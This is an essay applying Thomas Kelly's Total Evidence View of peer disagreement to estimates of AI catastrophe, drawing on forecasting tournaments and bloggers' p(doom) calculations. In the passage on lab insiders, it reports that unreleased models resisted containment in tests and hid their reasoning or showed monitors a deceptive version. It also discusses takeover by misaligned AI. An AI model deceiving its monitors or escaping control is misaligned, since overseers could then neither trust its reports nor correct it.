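# Thomas Kelly's Total Evidence View and Disagreement over the Probability of AI Catastrophe

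## What Kelly argued about disagreement between peers

The Total Evidence View is a position in epistemology about what a person should believe on learning that someone equally well informed, and equally good at judging such matters, has reached a different conclusion. In his 2010 book chapter *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, the Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly argued that the person should weigh the original evidence and the fact of the disagreement together, and that neither is enough to settle the matter alone.

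Suppose Ruth and Daniel have read the same papers and arguments about the dangers of AI. Ruth thinks there is a 40% chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. Daniel thinks the chance is 1%. They compare arguments and find that neither has seen anything the other has missed. What should each of them believe now?

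Their two figures are examples of p(doom), a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Definitions and time limits vary, so two figures are comparable only if both come with an outcome and a date. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, points out that there is little empirical evidence and that experts often rely on their best guesses. Still, the dispute at least fits Kelly's argument, which concerns questions with a fact of the matter. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of what leading proponents and critics of AI said on the Lex Fridman podcast, found them divided mainly over causes and predictions and much less over morals.

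In *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2005), Kelly calls two people epistemic peers on a question when they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments, and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. In his 2010 chapter, he states the second condition as roughly equal reliability in judging the question. First-order evidence bears directly on the question, and here it includes how AI systems behave and the arguments about what more capable ones would do. Higher-order evidence bears on how well someone has judged the first-order evidence, and the standard example is the fact that a peer disagrees. Whiting explains in *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* that this distinction matches two ways in which people go wrong, by lacking information or by mishandling the information they have.

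Ruth's 40% is her independent impression (some say inside view), the estimate she reached from the arguments alone, before adjusting for other people's opinions. Her all-things-considered estimate is the one she holds after that adjustment. If she instead adopted Daniel's 1% because he holds it, whatever she makes of his arguments, that would be deference. She might also defer to a panel of superforecasters, people whom researchers selected for an outstanding record on short-range questions whose answers became known.

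Kelly's chapter does not discuss AI, and no published work appears to apply the Total Evidence View by name to p(doom). The nearest scholarly discussion, *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (2025), treats disagreement as higher-order evidence about AI products, so that significant disagreement in a dataset about some types of posts is a reason to trust a system trained on it less. In a forum post, *Epistemic modesty and how I think about AI risk*, the writer asks readers for "meta-arguments" for deferring to one set of experts over another. This is a request for higher-order evidence, though the post does not use that term. The discussion of Ruth and Daniel that follows therefore extends Kelly's reasoning to a case he did not consider.

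### Splitting the difference and standing firm

On the Equal Weight View, one should give a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. It is the strongest form of conciliationism, the family of views on which one must move towards a peer who disagrees. In Kelly's example, an agnostic gives God's existence a probability of .5 and an atheist gives it .1, and both must move to .3. By the same averaging, Ruth and Daniel must both move to 20.5%. The philosophers Richard Feldman and Adam Elga have endorsed the view, and David Christensen has shown considerable sympathy for it.

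The Equal Weight View's best support comes from simple cases. In Kelly's Case 1, two people with equally good eyesight stand side by side at the finish of a very close horse race. One thinks Horse A has won, and the other thinks Horse B has. Once they compare notes, it seems plain that both should give up their opinion until they see a photograph. In Case 2, two people check their own thermometers, which have been equally reliable in the past, and one reads 68 degrees while the other reads 72. It would be silly for either person to keep trusting a reading because it came from their own thermometer. Likewise, if Ruth's judgement has been no more reliable than Daniel's, the fact that the 40% estimate is hers seems no better a reason for keeping it.

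Steadfastness is the opposing family of views, on which one may keep one's opinion, with little or no change, when a peer disagrees. The most extreme is what Kelly calls the No Independent Weight View, on which it can be perfectly reasonable, in at least some cases, to give a peer's opinion no weight at all. One version of this view allows both parties to keep their opinions. Another, the one Kelly sets out to refute, allows this only for the party who read the evidence correctly. If the arguments really support 1%, then on this second version Daniel may keep his estimate as though he had never met Ruth, and she should adopt his.

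### The Uniqueness Thesis

Kelly first argues that the Equal Weight View, which can look like common sense, commits its defenders to the strong claim that two different credences (degrees of confidence between 0 and 1) can never both be reasonable on the same evidence. Suppose two people share their evidence, and one has a credence of .7 in some hypothesis while the other's is slightly lower. Suppose too that both credences are reasonable on that evidence and that each person has known all along that the other's would be. Neither seems to have a reason to change their credence when they meet, but the Equal Weight View requires both to do so. The defender's best reply is to accept the strong claim and say that the case is therefore impossible.

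That claim is the Uniqueness Thesis, according to which a given body of evidence makes exactly one level of confidence in a given proposition rational. Kelly thinks it is false. He finds it somewhat plausible if belief comes in only three kinds (believing, disbelieving and suspending judgement), but less plausible the more finely we measure belief. The Equal Weight View, however, needs the fine measure. With only three kinds of belief, an atheist and an agnostic cannot split the difference, because there is nothing halfway between disbelief and suspended judgement. In Bayesian terms, the thesis amounts to there being a single rational set of starting probabilities, and Kelly observes that even Bayesians who put strict limits on starting probabilities usually reject that idea.

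The Uniqueness Thesis is hard to believe for p(doom) when the evidence is as thin as Lohn describes. It would mean that the arguments Ruth and Daniel have read support exactly one figure, perhaps 7%, and that a reader who concluded 8% had made a mistake. But one can reject the thesis, accept a fair range of estimates around the best one, and still conclude that if two people's estimates are as far apart as 1% and 40%, at least one of them has misread something.

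Kelly rejects the uniqueness thesis but grants it for the sake of argument. He admits that the case for it, by which he means a 2005 paper by Roger White, is formidable, and he does not try to answer it in the chapter. More importantly, he thinks the Equal Weight View fails even if uniqueness is true, and his argument is harder to dismiss because it concedes this much to the other side.

### What equal weight leaves out

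In Kelly's Case 4, two peers share a substantial body of evidence about a hypothesis, but one has a credence of .8 and the other .2. On the Equal Weight View, both should move to .5. Kelly objects that one can reach this verdict without knowing anything about the evidence. He then supposes that the evidence makes the hypothesis unlikely and that .2 is the reasonable response to it. The second peer holds .2 because she sees this, while the first has badly overrated the evidence. Before they meet, the first peer is clearly the one who ought to revise, yet the Equal Weight View requires each to move by .3 once they meet.

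At that point the two of them have the original evidence, the fact that one of them responded to it with .8, and the fact that the other responded with .2. If the answer is .5 whatever the original evidence was, then it depends only on the two opinions. Kelly allows that this would be right for a bystander who knew only those opinions. It might even be right for the peers themselves if they later forgot the evidence and remembered their numbers. He finds it mysterious that it should be right for people who still have the evidence.

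Kelly denies only that the two peers must adjust their credences by the same amount. He agrees that the peer at .8 should come down a long way, and he thinks it plausible that the peer at .2 should come up a little.

Case 5 illustrates the same problem more vividly. Two peers both accept and scrupulously follow the Equal Weight View. Their evidence counts against a hypothesis, and the rational credence is .3, but one arrives at .7 and the other at .9. They meet and settle on .8. On the Equal Weight View, .8 is now the reasonable credence for them, and anything lower would be unreasonable. Yet neither was reasonable in being so confident before they met, and since then each has only repeated the same weak case to the other. Kelly credits this objection to Aaron Bronfman. The same thing can happen with p(doom), whether two people have both been carried away by an alarming argument or have both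 dismissed it too quickly.

A defender might revise the view to say that splitting the difference is necessary for a reasonable opinion but not sufficient, since one must also have read the evidence correctly at the start. Kelly replies that in Case 4 the two peers end up with the same total evidence and the same credence of .5, yet the revised view implies that only one of them is reasonable, which also seems wrong. He also applies the original view to a single person. If the opinions of two peers, or of four, fix what it is rational to believe, it is hard to see why the opinion of one should not. But then someone who misreads the evidence and arrives at a credence of .7 is rational in holding it simply because she holds it, and there is no longer a difference between believing something and believing it rationally.

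Kelly's litmus paper objection starts from why other people's beliefs are evidence at all. A forecaster's prediction of rain is evidence of rain because her predictions go with rain more often than not, and litmus paper turning red is evidence of acid for the same reason. Kelly then imagines building a weather machine that enters a certain state before rain and is right 70% of the time, about as often as he and his peers are. The machine's state is ordinary first-order evidence, so on the Equal Weight View a peer's disagreement can swamp it. A peer's forecast can't be swamped in this way, even though it is no more reliable. The view therefore seems to have no reason to give beliefs all the weight and instruments none, since both are evidence on the same ground. One could reply that the machine is itself a peer, but Kelly thinks this reply is desperate, and nobody would call litmus paper a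 peer.

This last objection seems weaker than Cases 4 and 5, which do not depend on the comparison with litmus paper. A defender of equal weight can reply that a peer's opinion, unlike litmus paper, is evidence of whether one has read the litmus paper properly. Whiting makes a related point in a survey of the later literature, where he argues that evidence that one has reasoned badly need not be evidence that one's conclusion is false. If so, peer opinion is not just one more piece of evidence, and it may call for different treatment.

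Kelly accepts the usual verdict on the horse race and the thermometers but denies that it favours equal weight. The two spectators at the finish began with different evidence, since each had only his or her own view of the horses. Their pooled evidence favours neither horse, so anyone who goes by total evidence will also suspend judgement. The thermometers' owners can see only the readings, whereas peers who have compared notes have seen each other's reasoning. Ruth can ask Daniel why he says 1% and look for where his reasoning fails.

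### Why a peer still counts

None of this means Daniel may ignore Ruth. In Case 6, a mathematician working alone proves a long-open conjecture. The proof is sound, she recognizes that it is, and she is practically certain of the result. A colleague whose judgement she respects examines it very carefully and tells her it is unsound. Three more colleagues, each consulted separately, say the same. Eventually the whole profession rejects the proof.

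Although she is right and her colleagues are wrong, it would be unreasonable for her to remain practically certain, because their verdict is evidence even though it is misleading. Kelly infers that the first colleague's opinion must already carry some weight. If she could reasonably give it none, she would be exactly as confident when she met the second colleague as she was before she met the first. The same would be true with each later colleague, so the verdict of the whole profession would carry no weight.

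The reason is that nobody has a God's-eye view of their own performance. Kelly compares the mathematician to someone who reasons flawlessly while drunk. If she knows she is drunk, she should trust her reasoning less. Giving a dissenting peer's view no weight means being certain that the peer made the mistake, and one should not be certain of that even when it is true. The chapter departs here from Kelly's 2005 paper, which argued that a peer's disagreement does not by itself tend to make it less rational to keep one's view.

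### The Total Evidence View

According to Kelly's Total Evidence View, what it is reasonable to believe depends on both the first-order evidence and the higher-order evidence. Kelly argues that the Equal Weight View and the No Independent Weight View share a fault because each makes the answer depend on only one class of facts.

Kelly thinks it is a mistake to ask in the abstract whether the first-order evidence or the peers' opinions count for more, since there is no general answer. Sometimes the first-order evidence far outweighs the opinions. Suppose friends are splitting a restaurant bill, and one of them, normally good at sums, announces that each person owes $450, which is more than the whole bill. The others may dismiss her figure, however good her record. But as more peers weigh in, their opinions make up more of the total evidence, and with enough of them (provided they reached their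 opinions independently) the original arguments hardly matter. In that limit the Total Evidence View and the Equal Weight View recommend much the same thing.

Between these extremes, Kelly says which way a credence should move but gives no formula for how far. He argues that when two peers are equally confident on opposite sides, their opinions do not simply cancel out, because adding them to the evidence leaves a larger share of it favouring agnosticism. The reasonable credence therefore moves some way towards .5 without reaching it. This does not transfer directly to Ruth and Daniel, who are both below 50%. Each has learned that a peer thinks catastrophe less likely than not, which gives Daniel no reason to go all the way up to an even chance. They do each have a reason to move towards the other.

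How far Ruth and Daniel should each move depends on what the arguments support, but both think they have read the arguments correctly, and it may seem that nobody can say which of them has. Kelly thinks the situation is less symmetrical than it feels. Recognising that the evidence supports a conclusion justifies a person in thinking that it does. Someone who only seems to recognise this has less justification, even if the two feel equally sure. Elga, for one, objects that this makes it too easy to conclude that one is the better judge. Kelly concedes that nothing alerts a person who gets the evidence wrong, so someone can fall short of his standard for reasonable belief without being able to tell.

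The debate is still open. *More hope for conciliationism*, published in 2025, restates the difficulty that some part of the total evidence seems to go to waste whether one adopts a new opinion or keeps the old one. If uniqueness is granted, Kelly's position implies that Ruth and Daniel should end up at the same figure, because they now have the same total evidence. If the arguments they read support something close to 1%, the shared figure is above 1% but below the 20.5% that equal weight would give them, and Ruth must move much further than Daniel.

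## Deciding whose estimates count, and for how much

Ruth and Daniel are peers by stipulation. But someone who hears one estimate from a laboratory's chief executive and another from a panel of forecasters has to work out whether any of these people is a peer. Kelly's two conditions, having the same evidence and being about equally reliable, are a start. The estimates must also answer the same question, and agreement among many people may be much weaker evidence than their number suggests.

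### Comparing like with like

Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists several well-known estimates. Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, thinks the chance of human extinction within the next decade is over 10%. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sees a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", but gives no date. Paul Christiano, who has joined the board of Anthropic's rival OpenAI, expects that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without better safeguards, they will permanently lose control of it, and he adds that most people could then die. None of these outcomes is quite the same as existential catastrophe by 2100, to which Ruth gives 40%.

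Dates alone can make a large difference, because Hubinger's statement is consistent with very different probabilities of extinction by 2100. If the chance of extinction were a constant 10% per decade, the total chance by 2100 would be about 54%, which is higher than Ruth's figure. If instead nearly all the danger came in the first few years of superintelligence, and those years fell within the coming decade, the figure for 2100 might be barely above 10%.

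The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people make predictions, has run two studies that show how much the choice of outcome matters. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and experts estimated the chances of various disasters. In 2023 it brought together 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The table gives each group's final median. The tournament's figures are those that Hadshar reported with the institute.

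| Study | Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters (2022) or sceptics (2023) | AI experts (2022) or concerned group (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| 2022 | Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left, by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| 2023 | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse, by 2100 | 0.12% | 20% |
| 2023 | Extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, within a thousand years | 30% | 40% |

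In the 2023 study, the concerned group's estimate of the probability of catastrophe by 2100 was more than 160 times the sceptics'. But the two groups almost agreed about severe harm over a thousand years, so much of their dispute was about how soon AI would do great damage and how complete the damage would be. The study defined collapse narrowly, as a population below one million, or a tiny world economy, lasting at least a million years. An AI takeover that left several million people alive in a growing economy would not count, although Ruth might well call it permanent ruin.

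The form of the question also affects people's estimates. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked for odds instead, and gave examples of very unlikely events, the median fell by a factor of about a million. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, who led the tournament, says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". So if one person says 0.01% and another says 0.1%, they may disagree only about how to express a small chance as a number.

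Before Ruth counts someone as disagreeing with her, she should try to convert that person's estimate into one for the same outcome and date as her own. If she cannot do this even roughly, she learns very little from it about whether her 40% is right.

### Evidence that outsiders have not seen

Kelly's Case 7 generalizes the horse race example. Two people reasonably reach opposite conclusions from different evidence. When they pool it, the combined evidence favours neither conclusion, so both should end up midway between their original views.

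Pooling evidence can also lead two people to an estimate higher or lower than either held before. Suppose both initially give some outcome a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9), and each then finds a separate clue that raises their estimate to 20% (odds of 1 to 4). Each clue multiplies the odds by 2.25. If the clues are independent, together they support odds of 0.5625 to 1, or 36%, whereas the average of the two estimates is 20%.

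Staff at AI laboratories have evidence that the public lacks. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources, who said that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They also said that the models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that the most advanced have hidden their reasoning or shown human monitors a deceptive version of it. An employee who has watched such tests is not the peer of an outsider who has read only the published arguments. If the employee's estimate is higher, the outsider cannot explain the difference as a misreading of evidence they share.

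Ideally the outsider would judge the test results directly. An outsider who can't see them is like Kelly's bystander, who knows only what other people have concluded, and it seems reasonable to accept the employees' account of what happened in the tests. But estimating the risk of extinction also requires judging whether researchers will fix the problem and what an uncontrolled model would go on to do, and an outsider can assess many of the arguments on those points. The insiders disagree about them. Some of Mills's sources think the problem is fixable, while others are unconvinced and say the companies should stop training new models. If they have seen much the same tests, their dispute is closer to Kelly's kind of peer disagreement than any dispute between them and the public is.

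The employees' testimony also warrants some caution. Fortune (2026) quotes the claim that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". If this is true, it may be because people worry more as they see more, or because people who worry about AI are more likely to join these companies and stay. Alarmed employees also have more reason than calm ones to talk to a reporter. A survey of everyone who has access to the unreleased models would be much better evidence.

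### What track records can show

Kelly notes that it is much easier to check how reliable someone is about the weather than about metaphysics. AI catastrophe is closer to metaphysics in this respect, because nobody has a record of predicting such events correctly. Researchers have looked for substitutes for such a record, and the two studies in the table are the most careful attempts so far.

The 2022 tournament ran from June to October and had 169 participants, of whom 88 superforecasters and 30 AI experts answered the question about AI catastrophe. They refined their forecasts in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win prizes for good ones. The organisers could not wait until 2100 to score the long-range forecasts, so they rewarded people for predicting what the other participants would say, a method called reciprocal scoring. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability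 forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more when events were less likely to prove them wrong soon.

Hadshar reports that participants who did well at reciprocal scoring tended to give lower estimates of risk. Among the AI experts, the top fifth had a median of 3% for catastrophe by 2100, against 12% for the whole group. This seems a weak reason to prefer the lower figure, because the top fifth was only five people and the method rewards knowing what others think, which is a different skill from knowing what AI will do.

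The 2023 study shows that the gap was not simply due to people failing to listen, since each group learned to summarise the other's arguments well. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and everyone in the concerned group was an expert. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said that something other than the study's arguments had changed their minds. Some of the concerned group, for example, had become more hopeful because policymakers were paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

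If the two groups had regarded each other as peers and followed the Equal Weight View, both would have ended up with an estimate of about 12.5%. Kelly's view does not require that, but it does require anyone who has badly misread the arguments to change their estimate substantially, and neither group did. Either people on at least one side were unreasonable by Kelly's standard, or they had reason to think the others were less reliable than themselves.

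*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives more recent figures from a May and June survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and other experts, as well as superforecasters. The median expert puts the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow up to 2030 and at 10% if it is rapid. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Combining these figures into a single estimate requires deciding how likely each scenario is. The slow one looks less likely than it did in June since, as Mills reports, an Anthropic mathematician has now used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem for more than 150 years.

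Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament both expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and experts 8.6%. Across this and three other tests of AI ability, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts gave them 24.6%.

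The experts did better on all four tests. Multiplying the ratios of the two groups' probabilities on each test gives odds of about 65 to 1 in favour of the experts as judges of AI progress. That greatly overstates the evidence, because the tests were far from independent. Language models improved faster than people expected, which probably explains most of the results on all four. On the short-run questions as a whole, which also covered subjects such as climate technology and nuclear weapons, the two groups were about equally accurate.

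Hadshar reports survey answers that allow a rough estimate of how much this mistake about AI progress should lower one's trust in the superforecasters' estimates of risk. After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AI able to do all human work cheaply, or to transform the world as profoundly, would exist by 2070. Among those who replied, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%. So if the superforecasters were wrong only about the speed of AI progress, correcting the mistake makes their estimate four or five times as high, but still only a sixth of the experts'. The remaining gap reflects disagreement about what advanced AI would do once it existed, and AI's success in winning mathematics medals is little evidence about that.

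The 2023 study supports this reading. Its participants looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would do the most to bring the groups together. One of the best they found would close only about 5% of the gap on average. In the 2022 data, the Forecasting Research Institute found no correlation between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk.

Still, the same assumption may lie behind both the low forecasts of AI progress and the low estimates of risk. The sceptics in the 2023 study tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, which has been a poor guide to AI progress. This is a fair reason to trust their low risk estimates somewhat less. It is a weaker reason to trust the high ones, because the concerned group started from the assumption that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often meant extinction for less intelligent ones, and the Olympiad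 did not test that.

Superforecasters have also come to expect faster AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), they expect AI that can outperform most professionals at nearly all non-physical work to arrive in 2047, if it comes this century, while the experts' median is 2050. Anyone who quotes the superforecasters' 0.38% from 2022 as their current view is relying on an estimate they made when they expected much slower progress.

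When track records settle so little, one can still judge people by how they argue. In Kelly's Case 9, a student considers a classmate her peer after the first meeting of a seminar. Over the rest of the term, his arguments seem flimsy to her and his replies to objections weak, and by the end she no longer considers him a peer. Elga's position implies that she would need evidence from outside the disputed questions to downgrade him. Kelly thinks she can reasonably do so without it, provided that his replies really are weak and she is not too dogmatic to see their merits. Ruth may downgrade Daniel on the same conditions.

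### Counting independent opinions

Kelly thinks that a large number of people on one side of a question should not impress us unless they reached their views independently. He illustrates this with an old argument that God exists because everyone believes in God. Even if everyone did, the belief of several billion people would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because they have influenced one another and drawn on common sources. A handful of people who arrived at the belief separately might provide better evidence.

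His other example comes from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Nearly all the Oxford-trained philosophers of Cohen's generation accepted the distinction between analytic truths, which are true because of their meaning alone, and synthetic truths, which are not. Those who had studied at Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen could not believe this was an accident, and thought the students had found their own teachers' reasons especially persuasive. Kelly argues that if a student believes something because his teacher does, his belief adds no evidence to hers. He does not say that such students are unreliable, since a student with a good teacher may do well to follow her.

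Kelly puts no numbers on this, but a standard result in statistics does. Suppose that n people make estimates whose errors all have the same variance v, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. The error of their average then has a variance of v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m people with independent errors it would be v/m. If we set the two equal, the n people are worth

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

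independent ones. With 20 people and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to 20/10.5, or about 1.9. Adding more people hardly helps, because m can never exceed 1/r, which here is 2. Five people whose errors have a correlation of only 0.1 are worth about 3.6, which is more than any number of people at 0.5. The difficulty in using the formula for p(doom) is that nobody knows the errors, so nobody can measure r. One has to guess it from how people came by their opinions.

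In the AI safety community it is probably high. Many of its members know each other through effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the experts had attended one of the movement's meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The concerned participants in the 2023 study were referred by the wider movement and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study. Samotsvety Forecasting, whose members have strong track records, acknowledges that it leans somewhat towards effective altruism because it recruited some of its members through social connections. The group has put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 at 25%, assuming no catastrophe before such AI exists.

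AI safety researchers are also self-selected. Someone who finds the arguments for AI catastrophe weak is unlikely to spend a career on preventing it, so a survey of these researchers will find high estimates whether or not the arguments are good. The researchers may still be right, since sound arguments would also draw people into the field. But the share of them who are worried is poor evidence of the risk, and an outsider would learn more from reading their arguments.

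The institute's own figures may reflect this selection. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave a 12% chance to the death of more than 10% of humanity by 2100. The experts on the 2026 panel gave much the same outcome only a 10% chance, even assuming rapid progress. The two surveys differed in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Superforecasters are not independent of one another either. Hadshar points out that they are a relatively small social group and have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together. Kelly, crediting the philosopher Hartry Field, argues that if two people are bound to respond to the same evidence in the same way, their agreement counts as one piece of evidence even if they have never met. If most superforecasters begin by assuming that the world changes slowly, the estimates of 88 of them may provide only as much evidence as those of a few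 independent judges.

### What a published estimate already contains

In a recorded conversation in 2024, the Nobel-winning AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton gave two figures for the existential risk from AI. He said he actually thought the risk was more than 50%, but that he did not say so because other people thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he thought 10% to 20% was plausible. The higher figure is his independent impression, and the lower one is his all-things-considered estimate. Axios reports only the lower one, as Hinton's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction.

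Suppose, for simplicity, that Hinton's own impression is 50% and four colleagues each say 5%. The average of the five is 14%, and he gives this as his public figure. Ruth then averages the estimates all five people give her, 14% from Hinton and 5% from each colleague, and gets 6.8%, less than half of the 14% that the five impressions support. She has counted the colleagues twice, once in their own figures and once inside Hinton's. As a result, Hinton's own impression gets a twenty-fifth of the weight in her average, when it should get a fifth.

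If Ruth is going to adopt only one person's estimate, she should use Hinton's 10% to 20%, since it draws on more people's judgement. If she is going to combine many people's estimates, she needs his figure above 50%, and the same kind of figure from everyone else. Most people who publish an estimate do not say which kind it is. Ruth can ask them, and if she gets no answer, she can treat the estimate as partly a copy of other people's and give it less weight.

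Publicly stated estimates may also reflect mistakes about what other people think. Karger and colleagues found that participants who were very worried about AI overestimated other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk. Someone who makes that mistake and then adjusts towards the imagined consensus will not lower their estimate enough.

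## Combining one's own reading of the arguments with other people's estimates

Once Ruth knows whose estimates to count, she has to combine them with her own reading of the arguments. Most people who publish a p(doom) do not explain how they combined the two. In *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, the blogger Liam Robins (2025) set out every step of his calculation. A year later he set out another, which gave a figure more than six times as high.

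### An estimate built from eleven claims

Robins started from eleven claims collected by Liron Shapira, host of the show Doom Debates. Shapira holds that anyone who does not expect AI to doom humanity must accept at least one of them. Robins gave a 15% chance to the claim that AI able to outperform people at all significant mental tasks isn't coming soon, taking "soon" to mean by 2040. He gave a 50% chance to the claim that AI won't try to conquer the universe, and 20% to the claim that people can solve "superalignment", the problem of getting AI that is far more capable than humans to do what its creators want. He merged two of the eleven claims, left one out of the calculation, and combined the rest to reach his independent impression, a 30.63% chance that AI dooms humanity by 2040.

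He then multiplied it by three numbers that he called Bayes factors. One was 0.75, because earlier predictions of humanity's doom had all failed. Another was 0.2, because superforecasters thought the risk was tiny, and the last was 0.6, because AI developers and government officials did not act as if they were in danger. The result was 2.76%. Later that month he revised his impression to 37.5% and his final figure to 3.38%. One change seems to explain the revision, since lowering the chance that AI won't try to conquer the universe from 50% to 25% is enough to produce 37.5%.

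Commenters on the post corrected some of Robins's inputs. He had taken the superforecasters' figure, 0.12%, from the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study. One commenter pointed out that the organisers had deliberately looked for sceptics, so the figure was weak evidence about superforecasters in general. A participant in the study had a p(doom) of 20% to 30% but put literal extinction below 5%, because p(doom) also covers futures in which people survive but lose control over what happens to them. A government official told Robins that he greatly overestimated what top officials know and advised him to leave them out. Robins had also written that Dario Amodei was the only company head who regularly discussed the risk, but another commenter quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who had called the underlying risk "actually pretty high".

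Robins also made a mistake in the arithmetic. A Bayes factor is the probability of some evidence if a hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Updating on the evidence means multiplying the odds of the hypothesis by this factor, but Robins multiplied the probability. An estimate of 37.5% corresponds to odds of 0.6 to 1. His three factors multiply to 0.09, which lowers the odds to 0.054 to 1, or a probability of about 5.1%. The mistake matters more for higher estimates. Someone who was 99% sure of catastrophe would end up at 8.9% by Robins's method and at about 90% by the correct one.

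Odds also show better than percentage points how far someone has changed their mind about a small probability. When Robins debated Shapira, his estimate rose by only five percentage points, from 3% to 8%, but the odds nearly tripled.

### The second calculation

Robins (2026), in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*, raised his independent impression to 42.22%. After a year of rapid progress, he lowered his estimate of the chance that human-level AI isn't coming soon from 15% to 5%. He also lowered, from 30% to 15%, his estimate of the chance that intelligence makes an AI morally good, because more capable systems had still done things that they admitted were wrong. But he raised, from 20% to 30%, his estimate of the chance that people would catch and stop a rogue AI, because several alarming but limited incidents had made companies and officials pay attention.

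He gives superintelligence a 94% chance of arriving. In about half of those cases (47% of all cases), it is dangerous and nobody has aligned it. Allowing for the chance that people stop it or that it spares them reduces this to 33%. In the other 47% of cases, superintelligence is not a threat of this kind, but he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that things go badly anyway, which adds another 9%. The dangers of this second kind that he discussed in his 2025 post included permanent dictatorship and war between rival AIs.

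Robins's treatment of other people's opinions changed much more. He dropped the factor for failed predictions of doom, arguing that most came from cranks and that nobody would be alive to record a correct one. He also dropped the factor for developers and officials, since people can miss a danger, or see it and carry on regardless. Besides, they were no longer silent, and more than 1,300 employees of AI laboratories had signed a statement calling for the government to help slow development. He kept only the superforecasters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, their median was 0.88%, and he gave this a weight of 60%:

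0.6 × 0.88% + 0.4 × 42.22% = 17.42%

Robins acknowledges that most of the increase comes from the change of method. If he had applied the new method to his old impression of 37.5%, he would already have reached 15.5%.

Robins's choice of whom to leave out is questionable. He gives no weight to the insiders' alarm in 2026, which should count as evidence of danger if their silence in 2025 counted as evidence of safety. His average also excludes AI experts and the public, who he notes gave higher estimates than the superforecasters in the same survey.

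The superforecasters were also answering a different question from Robins's. Their 0.88% is the chance that AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2050. A permanent dictatorship that killed few people would count towards Robins's 42.22% but not towards their figure. A disaster that killed a billion people and left the rest to recover would count only towards theirs. Robins compares the two figures as though both were for 2050. The superforecasters' median for AI killing at least 10% of humanity by 2100 was 2.4%.

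### Averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds

Robins says that his 60% weight is largely arbitrary, and that he could have made the adjustment logarithmically instead of linearly. This second choice turns out to matter more than the weight. A linear average is an average of the probabilities themselves. The alternative is to average their log-odds, the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to raising each person's odds to the power of their weight and multiplying the results. With Robins's weights this gives

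(0.4222/0.5778)^0.4 × (0.0088/0.9912)^0.6 ≈ 0.052

These are odds of 0.052 to 1, or a probability of about 4.9%. To reach that figure by averaging probabilities, he would have had to give the superforecasters a weight of about 90%.

| How Robins could treat the superforecasters' 0.88% | Resulting estimate |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | 42.22% |
| Average the probabilities, with equal weights | 21.55% |
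| Average the probabilities, with 60% on the superforecasters | 17.42% |
| Average the log-odds, with equal weights | 7.5% |
| Average the log-odds, with 60% on the superforecasters | 4.9% |
| Defer to it completely | 0.88% |

The equal-weight rows count the superforecasters' median as the opinion of a single peer.

Neither kind of average is clearly right. If the superforecasters had said 0.0088%, a hundredth of their actual estimate, the linear average would have fallen only from 17.4% to 16.9%. It can never fall below 16.9%, because Robins's own figure, weighted at 40%, contributes that much by itself. A linear average therefore makes almost no distinction between someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely and someone who thinks it nearly impossible. The log-odds average is much more sensitive to this difference and would have fallen from 4.9% to 0.3%. But people are bad at estimating very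 small probabilities, so it would be unwise to let the number of zeros in someone's estimate decide the result.

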